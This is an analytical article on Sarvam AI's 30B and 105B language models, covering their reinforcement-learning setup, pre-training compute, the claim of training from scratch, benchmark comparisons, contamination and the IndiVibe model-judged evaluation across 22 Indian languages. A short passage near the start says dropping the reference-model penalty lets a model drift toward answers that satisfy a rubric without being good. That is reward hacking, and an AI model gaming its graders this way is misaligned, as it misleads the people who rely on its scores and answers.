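The software treats the first factor as a fixed number. With a limit of 1.2, "wait" still counts, but with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5. MiniMax developed the method because the older limit tended to remove rare words like "wait", where a line of reasoning changes direction. Sarvam calls its formula "inspired by CISPO" and reports that it was more stable than the older kind, but has not published the formula or a comparison.

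Sarvam also left out the penalty that standard GRPO subtracts when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by fine-tuning. Sarvam did this because the penalty works against the reward, and it also saves running a second copy of the model. Without the penalty, the model can move further towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons. This risk is greater when answers are graded with a rubric, which a polished but poor answer can satisfy, than when a program checks a number.

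Sarvam reports consistent learning and "no evidence of reward collapse", but again provides no training curves. Its list of prompts for this stage doesn't mention safety. Sarvam also used no reference model, so training didn't directly penalize the models for losing the refusals they had learned in fine-tuning. The models may well have kept those refusals, but Sarvam's account doesn't show that they did.

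### How much computing the pre-training took

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter.

How long this much computation takes depends on the speed of the processors. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other processors. The table shows how long pre-training would take at different levels of efficiency on 4,096 H100s, the number NVIDIA gives for Sarvam's training.

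| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Operations | 2.3 × 10²³ | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Days at 40% efficiency | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Days at 30% efficiency | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Days at 20% efficiency | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Neither Sarvam nor NVIDIA has published the actual efficiency. Thirty per cent is a reasonable guess, since the processor-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, a model of similar design, imply about 35 per cent by the same formula. NVIDIA's statement that Sarvam achieved "near-linear" scaling doesn't establish the efficiency. It means that twice as many processors did almost twice as much work, which is possible even if each processor runs at only a fifth of its capacity.

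The formula also leaves out two parts of the arithmetic. The output table, which the active-parameter counts exclude, adds about 10 per cent for the 105B and 45 per cent for the 30B. Comparing each token with earlier ones adds about 13 per cent for the 105B, if most of its training texts had 4,096 tokens. With both corrections, training the 105B would take nearly nine days at 30 per cent efficiency.

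This estimate covers only one uninterrupted run. Sarvam also had to generate synthetic data, run ablations, restart after failures and produce all the answers for reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for this work, which may have taken longer in total than the final run. NVIDIA mentions month-long runs, but the early ones may have used smaller clusters. At 30 per cent efficiency, the 105B would take four weeks to train on 1,024 processors, the number Sarvam used for Sarvam 1.

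### The claim of training from scratch

The estimate makes it plausible that Sarvam started from random parameters, as it claims, but doesn't prove it. With thousands of H100s subsidised by the government, the company could afford to train the models that way.

The published settings are better evidence on whether Sarvam adapted an existing model. The simplest way to adapt a model is to keep its layout, as Sarvam did with Mistral Small. The new models, however, have far fewer layers than the obvious candidates, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek's large models. A developer could still remove layers from an existing model, or copy one of its networks many times to make experts, and then train the result further. That would normally leave some resemblance between the two sets of weights, although trillions of tokens of further training would weaken it. Sarvam's weights are public, so anyone can check for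 this.

The tokenizer is also some evidence that Sarvam trained the models from scratch. Raschka writes that Sarvam built and trained its own tokenizer, so the input and output tables can't have come unchanged from another model. This evidence is limited, because developers sometimes replace a model's tokenizer and keep its inner layers.

NVIDIA states that Sarvam pre-trained both models from scratch, along with a 3-billion-parameter model. It is the most useful of the outside parties that repeat this claim because its engineers worked on the models, but it is not neutral, since it also sold the processors and uses Sarvam in its marketing. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, also lists both as trained from scratch, but it cites Sarvam's own material. The Hugging Face pages for the 30B and the 105B name no base model, but the uploader supplies that information.

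Together, this evidence makes a good case for the claim, and nothing in the files contradicts it. Sarvam's use of a DeepSeek-style design is also consistent with the claim, because a published design specifies which calculations a model performs, and a developer can follow it with random starting parameters. Sarvam did not, however, invent latent attention or the way the router balances its experts.

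It is harder to establish how much the models learned from text written by other models. Training on such text, a form of distillation, is common and compatible with training from scratch, which refers only to the starting parameters. But it would mean that some of the models' ability came from another laboratory's work. Sarvam describes its datasets as "curated in-house", which could include selecting from outside collections, and the NVIDIA platform it used includes NVIDIA's own Nemotron datasets.

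Some of those collections contain text generated by other companies' models. For one of them, Nemotron-CC-v2, NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase web text. Sarvam's benchmark tables compare its models with a later version of that Qwen model. NVIDIA doesn't say which Nemotron datasets Sarvam used or for what, so Sarvam may not have trained its models on Nemotron-CC-v2. Without the training data or a detailed account of it, outsiders can't tell whether it did, whether benchmark questions appeared in the training text, or how much of the Indian-language material was original writing rather than translation.

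### What Sarvam has not published

Sarvam has not released the training data, the proportions of the data mixture, the share of each language or the training code. It has not published a full technical report, and its announcement omits details such reports usually include, such as the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of tokens in each phase. In December, most of the descriptive fields for Sarvam 105B on the government's repository still read "N.A."

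Other developers have disclosed more. Soket AI, another startup that the IndiaAI Mission supports, describes its 26-billion-parameter model in the *EKA-1 Technical Report*. The report names the optimizer and states that Soket trained the model on 6.5 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection twice that size in 39 natural languages. NVIDIA discloses even more about Nemotron 3 Super, listing all the training datasets and publishing a full training recipe.

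Sarvam's later releases have not supplied the missing information about training data. In July the company announced a platform called Epoch Builder Edition, which offers customers datasets and training tools. *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, describes new models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. These are separate models, and the report doesn't mention the data used to train the 30B or the 105B.

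Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reported that Sarvam was releasing "inference and training recipes" with the new weights in November, but didn't describe their contents. They could be anything from a full account of pre-training to a short script for fine-tuning the finished model. Sarvam's documentation for the revised 105B still refers readers to the March announcement for its training methods. It also repeats the March figure of 12 trillion tokens. Because it repeats the March benchmark scores too, the token figure may not have been updated, so it doesn't show whether the new weights had any further pre-training.

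## The company's scores on standard benchmarks

In March Sarvam published benchmark scores in its written announcement and in the model cards, the notes that accompany the files on Hugging Face. It tested its own two models and compared the results with figures for 14 others. By these figures, Sarvam 30B roughly matches the best-known reasoning models of its size, and Sarvam 105B outperforms two of its three open rivals. The scores are for the March weights, not the revised November ones, and outside testers later reported lower results.

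### Sarvam 30B against models of similar size

The table gives the announcement's figures for Sarvam 30B and three of the models Sarvam named at the launch. Most of the figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 27B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math500 | 500 competition-style maths problems | 97.0 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 94.2 |
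| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | Basic Python exercises | 92.7 | 81.8 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems | 70.0 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 85.1 | 81.2 | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| MMLU Pro | A harder version with more options | 80.0 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Arena Hard v2 | Open-ended requests, marked by a model judge | 49.0 | 50.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
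| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 66.5 | – | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| AIME 25 | 30 problems from a US maths contest | 80.0 | – | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | Harvard–MIT contest problems | 73.3 | – | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | The same contest, nine months later | 74.2 | – | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Beyond AIME | Maths problems harder than AIME's | 58.3 | – | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | Facts that are hard to find on the web | 35.5 | – | 2.9 | 28.3 |
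| SWE-bench Verified | Real bugs in Python projects | 34.0 | – | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Tau2 | Customer service with tools and rules | 45.7 | – | 47.7 | 48.7 |

The 30B beats Gemma on six benchmarks and loses on one. It loses to Qwen on ten and wins on five, and it loses to GPT-OSS-20B on eight, wins on six and ties on one. Most of the gaps are small, though. The median gap is 1.6 points in Qwen's favour and 0.2 points in GPT-OSS-20B's, so it's fair to call the 30B competitive with these two models, but not better.

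Gemma is a weak comparison for Sarvam 30B because it is not a reasoning model. This hurts it most on contest programming, where it scores 28 against Sarvam 30B's 70. Sarvam left Gemma's scores blank on the eight reasoning and agentic benchmarks. Gemma scores higher only on Arena Hard, the benchmark closest to ordinary requests. In Sarvam's favour, the 30B uses only 2.4 billion parameters for each token, while Gemma uses all 27 billion of its own. But Google's later model of this size, Gemma 4 26B, is a reasoning model. Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, a copy of an NVIDIA model card, lists it at 79.6 on GPQA Diamond, 13 points above Sarvam 30B.

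Among the other rivals, the 30B beats Mistral's model on six benchmarks and loses on one. It beats OLMo nine to three but loses to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano ten to five. Its worst result is against Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash, which wins 11 benchmarks, loses three and ties one. Outlook Business did not list that model among the rivals at the launch. Sarvam added it in March, although the comparison made the 30B look worse.

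Compared with all seven other models, the 30B does best on LiveCodeBench and MMLU Pro, coming second on both. It comes only sixth of eight on Arena Hard, although Kumar presented it as a workhorse for conversation.

### Where the rivals' scores came from

Sarvam AI gives the settings it used for its own models but no sources for the rivals' scores, many of which it appears to have copied. NVIDIA published a table in December 2025 that covers Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on seven of the same benchmarks, and 19 of its 21 scores match Sarvam's to one decimal place. Both tables give GPT-OSS-20B a Tau2 average of 48.7, which doesn't equal the average of the three scores listed above it in NVIDIA's table. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its own model, gives 47.5. Sarvam may also have dropped a digit from Qwen's BrowseComp score, which is 2.29 in Z.ai's table for *GLM-4.7-Flash*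 and 2.9 in Sarvam's.

Developers often reuse published scores because it saves money and because a rival model's own developer probably knows how to get the best results from it. The two scores that don't match NVIDIA's are both on Arena Hard, where Sarvam's figures for Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B are about 14 points higher than NVIDIA's. With NVIDIA's figure of 48.6 for GPT-OSS-20B, Sarvam 30B would have beaten that model by a fraction of a point.

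Reusing a score is more of a problem when the score depends on software that the tester supplies. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a bug description and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. It works through a harness, a program that lets it read files, run commands and make edits. NVIDIA tested the rival models itself with an open-source harness called OpenHands, and GPT-OSS-20B solved 34.0 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 60.7 per cent for the same model.

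Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, confirmed the higher figure. He gave the model no tools and recorded which ones it tried to call, to work out which it had learned to use in training. He then built a harness with those tools and the model's native message format, and the model solved 60.4 per cent of the problems. Reported scores for the larger GPT-OSS-120B vary even more. OpenAI reports 62.4 per cent, Sarvam's table has 50.6, and the public leaderboard that Mavrin cites has 26.

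Sarvam 30B ties GPT-OSS-20B at 34.0 on NVIDIA's figure for the OpenAI model, but loses heavily on OpenAI's own figure, which would make the count nine to six. NVIDIA used OpenHands, so its figure would be the fairer one if Sarvam had too, but Sarvam doesn't name the harness it used for the 30B. For the 105B it names SWE-Agent, another open-source harness. The 105B might also do better with different tools, though Sarvam was in the best position to choose them.

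### Sarvam 105B against open models of its size

Sarvam compared the 105B with three open reasoning models: Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The only new benchmark in this table is IF Eval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GLM-4.5-Air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
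| Math500 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| MMLU | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 71.0 | 88.5 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| IF Eval | 84.8 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 83.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| AIME 25 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
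| Beyond AIME | 69.1 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | – | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 50.6 | 34.46 | 57.6 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 53.2 |

The 105B scores higher than GLM-4.5-Air on 13 benchmarks and lower on one, and higher than Qwen3-Next on 12 and lower on two. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it scores higher on five and lower on eight. Sarvam's statement that the 105B matches or outperforms most models of its class therefore holds for two of these three models. GPT-OSS-120B had already been available for half a year when the 105B launched. Defining the class by total parameters favors Sarvam, because the 105B uses about twice as many active parameters per token as GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion, and Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion.

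Six of the 12 wins over Qwen3-Next are by less than three points. The larger leads are in contest maths, customer service and web search. On BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, the 105B scores 49.5, more than twice the 21.3 that Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists for GLM-4.5-Air and almost the same as the 49.7 it lists for OpenAI's o3. But BrowseComp scores depend partly on the search tool, and Sarvam doesn't describe its own, so part of its lead over GLM-4.5-Air may come from better search.

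### Sarvam 105B against larger and closed models

A separate table in Sarvam AI's announcement compares the 105B with DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It adds the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 0528 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
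| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 25 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 64.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 55.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 81.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
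| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

The 105B scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on seven of the nine benchmarks, and higher than R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five each. It scores lower than o4-mini on six. All four of these models came out between April and June 2025, so they were eight to ten months old when the 105B launched, and their developers had since released better ones.

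The count against R1 depends on an incorrect score. The column is headed R1 0528, the improved version DeepSeek released in May 2025, and its maths, science and coding scores are for that version. But its score of 8.5 on Humanity's Last Exam is for the original R1, released that January. DeepSeek's model card, as hosted by NVIDIA, gives R1-0528 a score of 17.7, and VentureBeat also reported the rise from 8.5 to 17.7. With that score, the 105B loses to R1-0528 by five to four.

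In February, Kumar claimed only that the 105B beat DeepSeek R1 on several benchmarks, which is true of both versions of R1. The card also has scores for the January version on seven of the nine benchmarks. The 105B scores higher on five of these and lower on MMLU Pro and SWE-bench Verified. That is a good result for a model about a sixth as large, though R1 was over a year old by then.

The 105B has the lowest SWE-bench Verified score in this table. The scores come from different harnesses (DeepSeek used one called Agentless), but the 105B trails o4-mini and Claude by more than 20 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to the harnesses without evidence.

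### Scores that differ between the documents

The announcement and the model cards disagree on two scores, and the cards have rows that the announcement omits.

Qwen3-Next scores 34.46 on SWE-bench Verified in the announcement but 60.9 on Sarvam AI's model card for the 105B. The 105B beats the lower score by ten points but trails the higher one by 16, which would put it last of the four models and change its count against Qwen3-Next to 11 to three. Sarvam doesn't explain either number. The two scores might come from different test harnesses, but both documents name the same harness for this benchmark.

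The 30B's AIME score is 80.0 in the announcement's table but 88.3 in the text below it. The model card also lists 88.3, which would put the 30B ahead of Qwen3-30B on that benchmark and make the count nine to six. The lower figure looks more likely because the 105B has the same pair of scores, 88.3 without tools and 96.7 with them, so someone may have copied them across. The 30B also trails the 105B by 11 to 13 points on the other three maths contests. It would trail by 8 points on AIME if it scored 80.0, but 88.3 would make the two models equal.

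Sarvam reports Writing Bench scores on the model cards but not in the announcement. The benchmark consists of longer writing tasks graded by a separate model. The 105B comes last with 80.5, behind GLM-4.5-Air at 83.8, Qwen3-Next at 84.6 and GPT-OSS-120B at 86.5. The 30B comes fifth of eight. GPT-OSS-120B also beats the 105B by 17.5 points on Arena Hard, which is in the announcement. Sarvam's models therefore seem weaker at open-ended writing than at problems with one right answer.

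The 30B's card also reports a score on MILU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Indian languages and the only established Indian-language benchmark in Sarvam's tables. The 30B scores 76.8, second to Qwen3-30B, a model of the same size, which scores 82.6, although Sarvam claims the state of the art in Indian languages. MILU mainly tests knowledge and comprehension, so the 30B could still write better Hindi or Tamil than Qwen3-30B does. The 105B's card has no MILU score.

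### High scores and small tests

Several of these benchmarks have become too easy to separate good models. On Math500, the scores of the 105B and Qwen3-Next correspond to 493 and 491 right answers out of 500, a difference too small to show which is better at maths. Weak models still score much lower (the Mistral model scores 69.4), so a score of 98 shows that a model can reliably do problems of this kind, but not how far its ability extends beyond them. Beyond AIME is more useful for measuring that, because even the best model in Sarvam's tables gets three in ten problems wrong.

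Other benchmarks are hard enough but short. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 105B leads Qwen3-Next by half a point, or about a seventh of a problem, averaged over several attempts. Chance also affects scores, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Mavrin estimated this effect for GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 91.7 on AIME with tools, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87.5 to 95.0. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the interval was 56.2 to 64.8.

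Sarvam published no intervals. If its scores are about as uncertain, many wins and losses of one or two points could reverse in a second run. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to which model is better, and a count of five to four, unlike one of 13 to one, shows only that two models are close.

### Public questions

Most of the benchmarks are on the web, often with answers, so they can end up in a model's training text. MMLU, HumanEval, MBPP and the problems in Math500 have been online since 2020 or 2021. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer, so its score can overstate how well it answers new questions. Developers call this contamination. It can happen unintentionally, and it can affect Sarvam's rivals as much as Sarvam.

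The problem is well documented for SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026, between Sarvam's launch and its release of the weights, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Engineers also reviewed 138 of the tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59 per cent of those reviewed, such as tests that require a function name missing from the description. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

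At least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. That could hold back a model that solves 80 per cent of the tasks, but it doesn't explain why the 105B solves only 45 per cent. The comparison still has some meaning because all the models were tested on the same tasks, but the faults make it uncertain how much of a rival's lead comes from skill and how much from memory.

Sarvam's tables allow a partial check on whether seeing problems in training raised the models' maths scores. The company gives both models a knowledge cutoff of June 2025, which falls between the Harvard–MIT contests of February and November 2025. If memorisation had raised the February scores, the November scores should be lower. But the 105B scores 85.8 on both contests, and the 30B scores 73.3 in February and 74.2 in November. This is good evidence that the models can solve contest problems they haven't seen. It isn't conclusive,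 because the two contests may differ in difficulty and Sarvam doesn't say whether the cutoff also applies to the prompts it used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### An entrance exam and a programming contest

Sarvam also ran two tests on questions from 2026. One was JEE Main, the national entrance exam for engineering colleges, which over a million students take. The company used the paper from the second shift on 28 January, with solutions from the coaching company Allen. The 105B answered 70 of the 75 questions correctly at the first attempt: 22 of 25 in physics, 23 of 25 in chemistry and all 25 in maths. The exam gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so the model would score 275 out of 300. Sarvam also reports a perfect score when the model gets two attempts at each question and only one has to be right, but students get a single attempt.

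Twelve of the exam questions contained diagrams. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described each diagram in writing, and the 105B worked from the description. Reading a circuit or graph correctly can be a large part of solving a physics problem, so those answers are partly Gemini's work. Even with this help, most of the 105B's physics mistakes were on diagram questions. From Sarvam's breakdown, the model must have answered at least 60 of the 63 text-only questions correctly, so the exam result doesn't depend on Gemini's help.

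The other test was a round on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. Sarvam chose a February round in Division 3, which is meant for less experienced contestants. Both models wrote Python solutions to the eight problems. Staff submitted these by hand, and the site's own tests checked them. The 105B solved six problems on the first attempt and no more when allowed four attempts. The 30B solved four on the first attempt and five within four attempts.

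Both tests took place after the models' knowledge cutoff, which makes memorised answers unlikely. Exam questions follow familiar patterns and years of old JEE papers are online, but students also prepare with these papers. Sarvam ran no rival model on either test, so the results don't show how its models rank against others. The Codeforces round had only eight problems, and solving six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent on problems of this kind.

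## The company's comparison in 22 Indian languages

Apart from MILU, the benchmarks in Sarvam's tables test models in English or in code. To support its claims about Indian languages, the company built its own test, IndiVibe, in which a Google model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of its comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89 per cent. For the 105B, this is the only Indian-language result Sarvam published in March.

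### How the test works

Sarvam AI started with 110 English prompts: 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and engineering, maths, and coding. It translated each prompt into the 22 scheduled languages, in both native script and Latin letters, which made 4,840 prompts, or 220 per language.

The judge, Gemini 3, compares the answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness (relevance, completeness and correctness), and verbosity. Sarvam found that judging the correctness of complex answers directly in languages with little written material can be "noisy and inconsistent", so it had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers in English. Gemini uses these only to judge usefulness.

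Giving the judge a reference answer makes sense for maths, because the judge can check the final number against it even if it handles Santali poorly. The reference helps less with chat, where there is rarely one right answer and it may bias the judge towards replies that resemble Claude's.

IndiVibe requires full answers of the kind a user would read, while MILU uses multiple-choice questions. Sarvam published the dataset, so others can repeat the test with different models or a different judge.

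### The results

| | All prompts | Science, maths and coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 105B | 90% | 84% |
| Sarvam 30B | 89% | 87% |

In the text of the announcement, Sarvam doesn't name the rival models, explain how it counted ties or give results by language. It says only that the 105B "significantly outperforms all models we evaluated". The most likely rivals are the models in Sarvam's other tables, where it compares the 30B with one set of models and the 105B with another. Different rivals would explain why the 30B has the higher win rate in technical subjects, although it never beats the 105B on the standard benchmarks. If the rivals did differ, the two rows can't show which Sarvam model is better.

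If every prompt counts equally, the table also implies a win rate for chat, *c*:

(50 × c + 60 × 84) / 110 = 90, so c ≈ 97

By this calculation, the 105B would have won about 97 per cent of its chat comparisons and the 30B about 91 per cent. Both models did better in conversation than in technical subjects.

Sarvam describes the 90 per cent as an average "across all benchmarked dimensions", meaning the four criteria, so the figure may combine four separate win rates. If so, the 105B could have won every comparison on fluency, script and verbosity but only 60 per cent on usefulness, and still averaged 90. In technical subjects, an average of 84 would allow a usefulness rate as low as 36 per cent. These are extreme cases, and the real figures are probably more even. But only usefulness includes correctness, so its win rate would be more informative than the average.

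How ties are counted could matter just as much. Suppose a model wins 60 comparisons out of 100, ties 33 and loses 7. Its win rate is about 90 per cent if ties are left out, 76.5 per cent if each tie counts as half a win, and 60 per cent if ties count as losses.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate measures how often one model's answers are judged better than another's, not how often they are correct. If two models answer the same maths questions in an Indian language, the one that writes the language much better could have the higher win rate without getting more answers right.

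| | Questions | A wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both answers right | 15 | 14 |
| Only A right | 25 | 25 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 |
| Both answers wrong | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

Model A wins 84 per cent of the comparisons, the same rate as Sarvam 105B in technical subjects, but gets 60 of the 100 questions wrong. Most of its wins come from questions that neither model can answer, where the judge prefers the more fluent wrong answer. A model could also win 84 per cent of comparisons against a stronger rival while getting nearly every question right, so the win rate alone doesn't show how accurate a model is.

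Results on other tests suggest that much of Sarvam's lead comes from how well its models write the languages. The 30B ranked low on Arena Hard, which is in English, and trailed Qwen3-30B on MILU, which tests knowledge in Indian languages. If IndiVibe used the same rivals, the 30B beat models that outscored it on one or both of those tests. Better writing would still be valuable to someone who wants a readable reply in Tamil.

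The 105B's results in Indian languages depend heavily on the measure. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives later results from Sarvam's internal tests of a revised 105B. On an Indian-language measure that the report doesn't name, the original model scored 30.1 and the revision 79.1. The scale may not be comparable to IndiVibe's, but the original evidently still had a lot of room to improve, even though it won nine in ten of its IndiVibe comparisons.

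### Romanized writing

The best argument for IndiVibe's design is that half of its prompts are in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of WhatsApp messages in which patients wrote 83 per cent of the Hindi messages and 73 per cent of the Telugu ones in Latin letters. It also names three established multilingual benchmarks that contain no romanized text. A developer who relied on such benchmarks could release a model without noticing that it fails most of its users.

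Their November 2026 study shows what those failures look like. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B to rewrite 142 English questions and their answers in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The study didn't include a Sarvam model or any other model trained specifically for Indian languages. Two automatic metrics measured how close each rewritten answer was to the English original. Native speakers then gave 72 of the answers a score out of 12 for naturalness, grammar, word choice, register (how formal the language is) and usability.

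The metrics did not detect some obvious failures. In 16 of its 142 Telugu answers, Qwen copied the English word for word. One metric gave these copies a perfect 1.0 because they were identical to the original, while Qwen's romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Gemini put native-script or other non-Latin characters into 24 of its Telugu answers, including a Russian word in one. The native speakers also found that some of Gemini's answers were too formal for a casual conversation and that others read like English sentences with Indian words substituted in.

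Sharma and colleagues' claim that one metric understates the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude 357-fold is less convincing. Native speakers gave the models average grades of 10.73 and 9.30 on a 12-point scale, while the metric put them 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers divided one gap by the other without converting them to a common scale, on which the ratio is about 30. The grades also cover only about 18 answers per model, many of which the researchers chose because they looked like failures, and each language had a single grader. The ranking of the two models is therefore uncertain, but answers left in English are clear failures regardless of the grader.

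IndiVibe should catch the worst of these failures, because its judge, Gemini 3, checks the language and script of each answer. Whether it also catches stiff or translated-sounding prose depends on how well Gemini 3 recognises natural writing in the 22 languages.

### How far to trust the judge

Sharma and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 grade answers, and its scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one Gemini answer 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3. This is a good reason to check some of Gemini's choices in IndiVibe against native speakers', and Sarvam's announcement mentions no such check. The study doesn't provide an error rate for IndiVibe, which uses a different judge. Choosing the better of two answers is also usually easier than scoring one, and the study's sample contained an unusual number of failures.

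Random mistakes by Gemini, the judge, would pull a high win rate down towards 50 per cent, which is roughly what each model would get if the judge chose at random. If Gemini picked the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, a measured rate of 90 per cent would mean a true rate of about 94 per cent. Only a consistent preference for something in Sarvam's answers could raise the measured rate above the true rate.

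Model judges tend to favour long and confident answers, whichever answer they see first, and text that resembles their own. Sarvam's verbosity criterion may offset the preference for long answers. Developers usually correct for order by running each comparison twice with the answers swapped, but Sarvam doesn't say in its announcement whether it did this. If one of the rivals was a Google model, a preference for text like its own would make Gemini judge Sarvam more harshly.

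Sarvam's training could also have raised its models' scores with this kind of judge, because the rubrics and the rewards for short answers in its reinforcement learning overlap with the criteria Gemini uses in IndiVibe.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, list IndiVibe as a "human-preference evaluation", although a model judged the answers. In their survey, from the authority that runs Aadhaar, they found that Indian developers have no common test for Indian languages, and they gave the field zero out of two for independent verification.

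AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* does measure human preference. A user enters a prompt in any language or mixture of languages, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a strength, *s*, such that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This puts models that faced different opponents on one scale, which Sarvam's two averages don't do. A 90 per cent win rate corresponds to a difference of 2.2 in strength, but nobody can place the 105B on the scale without knowing its rivals' strengths. Voting also has a weakness, because the results depend on who votes, and few voters are likely to write in Bodo or Dogri.

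### Translated prompts and the smaller languages

The comparison uses the same 110 prompts in every language, so the questions are in principle equally hard in Hindi and Santali, and a difference in results is some evidence of how well the model knows each language. But the prompts reflect what someone asked in English. People writing in Maithili or Konkani may ask about different things, and may word the same question in ways that a translator wouldn't.

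Sarvam AI doesn't say in its announcement who or what translated the prompts. If a machine did, its mistakes would make some prompts unclear, especially in the languages with the least text, where machine translation is weakest. If Sarvam used its own translation system, the wording might also be more familiar to its models than to rival models. The romanized versions raise a similar problem, because a single system tends to spell more consistently than people do. IndiVibe also has no separate set of code-mixed prompts, although Sarvam AI says the 30B supports code-mixed text.

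Translation also makes the test look larger than it is. The 2,640 technical prompts are 60 questions in 44 versions each. The margin of error on the 105B's 84 per cent would be about 1.4 points either way if all the prompts were independent, and about 9 points if all the versions of a question had the same result. The true figure is between the two, so the three-point difference between the two Sarvam models in technical subjects may be due to chance. Results for one subject in one language and script would be even less certain, because each would come from only 20 prompts.

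The choice of languages raises another question, because Sarvam's training focused on the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The other twelve supply 2,640 of IndiVibe's 4,840 prompts, or 55 per cent. One might suspect that a high average hides failures in those languages, but the arithmetic limits how bad they could be. Even if the 105B won every comparison in the ten main languages, it must have won about 82 per cent in the other twelve to average 90:

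(10 × 100 + 12 × 82) / 22 ≈ 90

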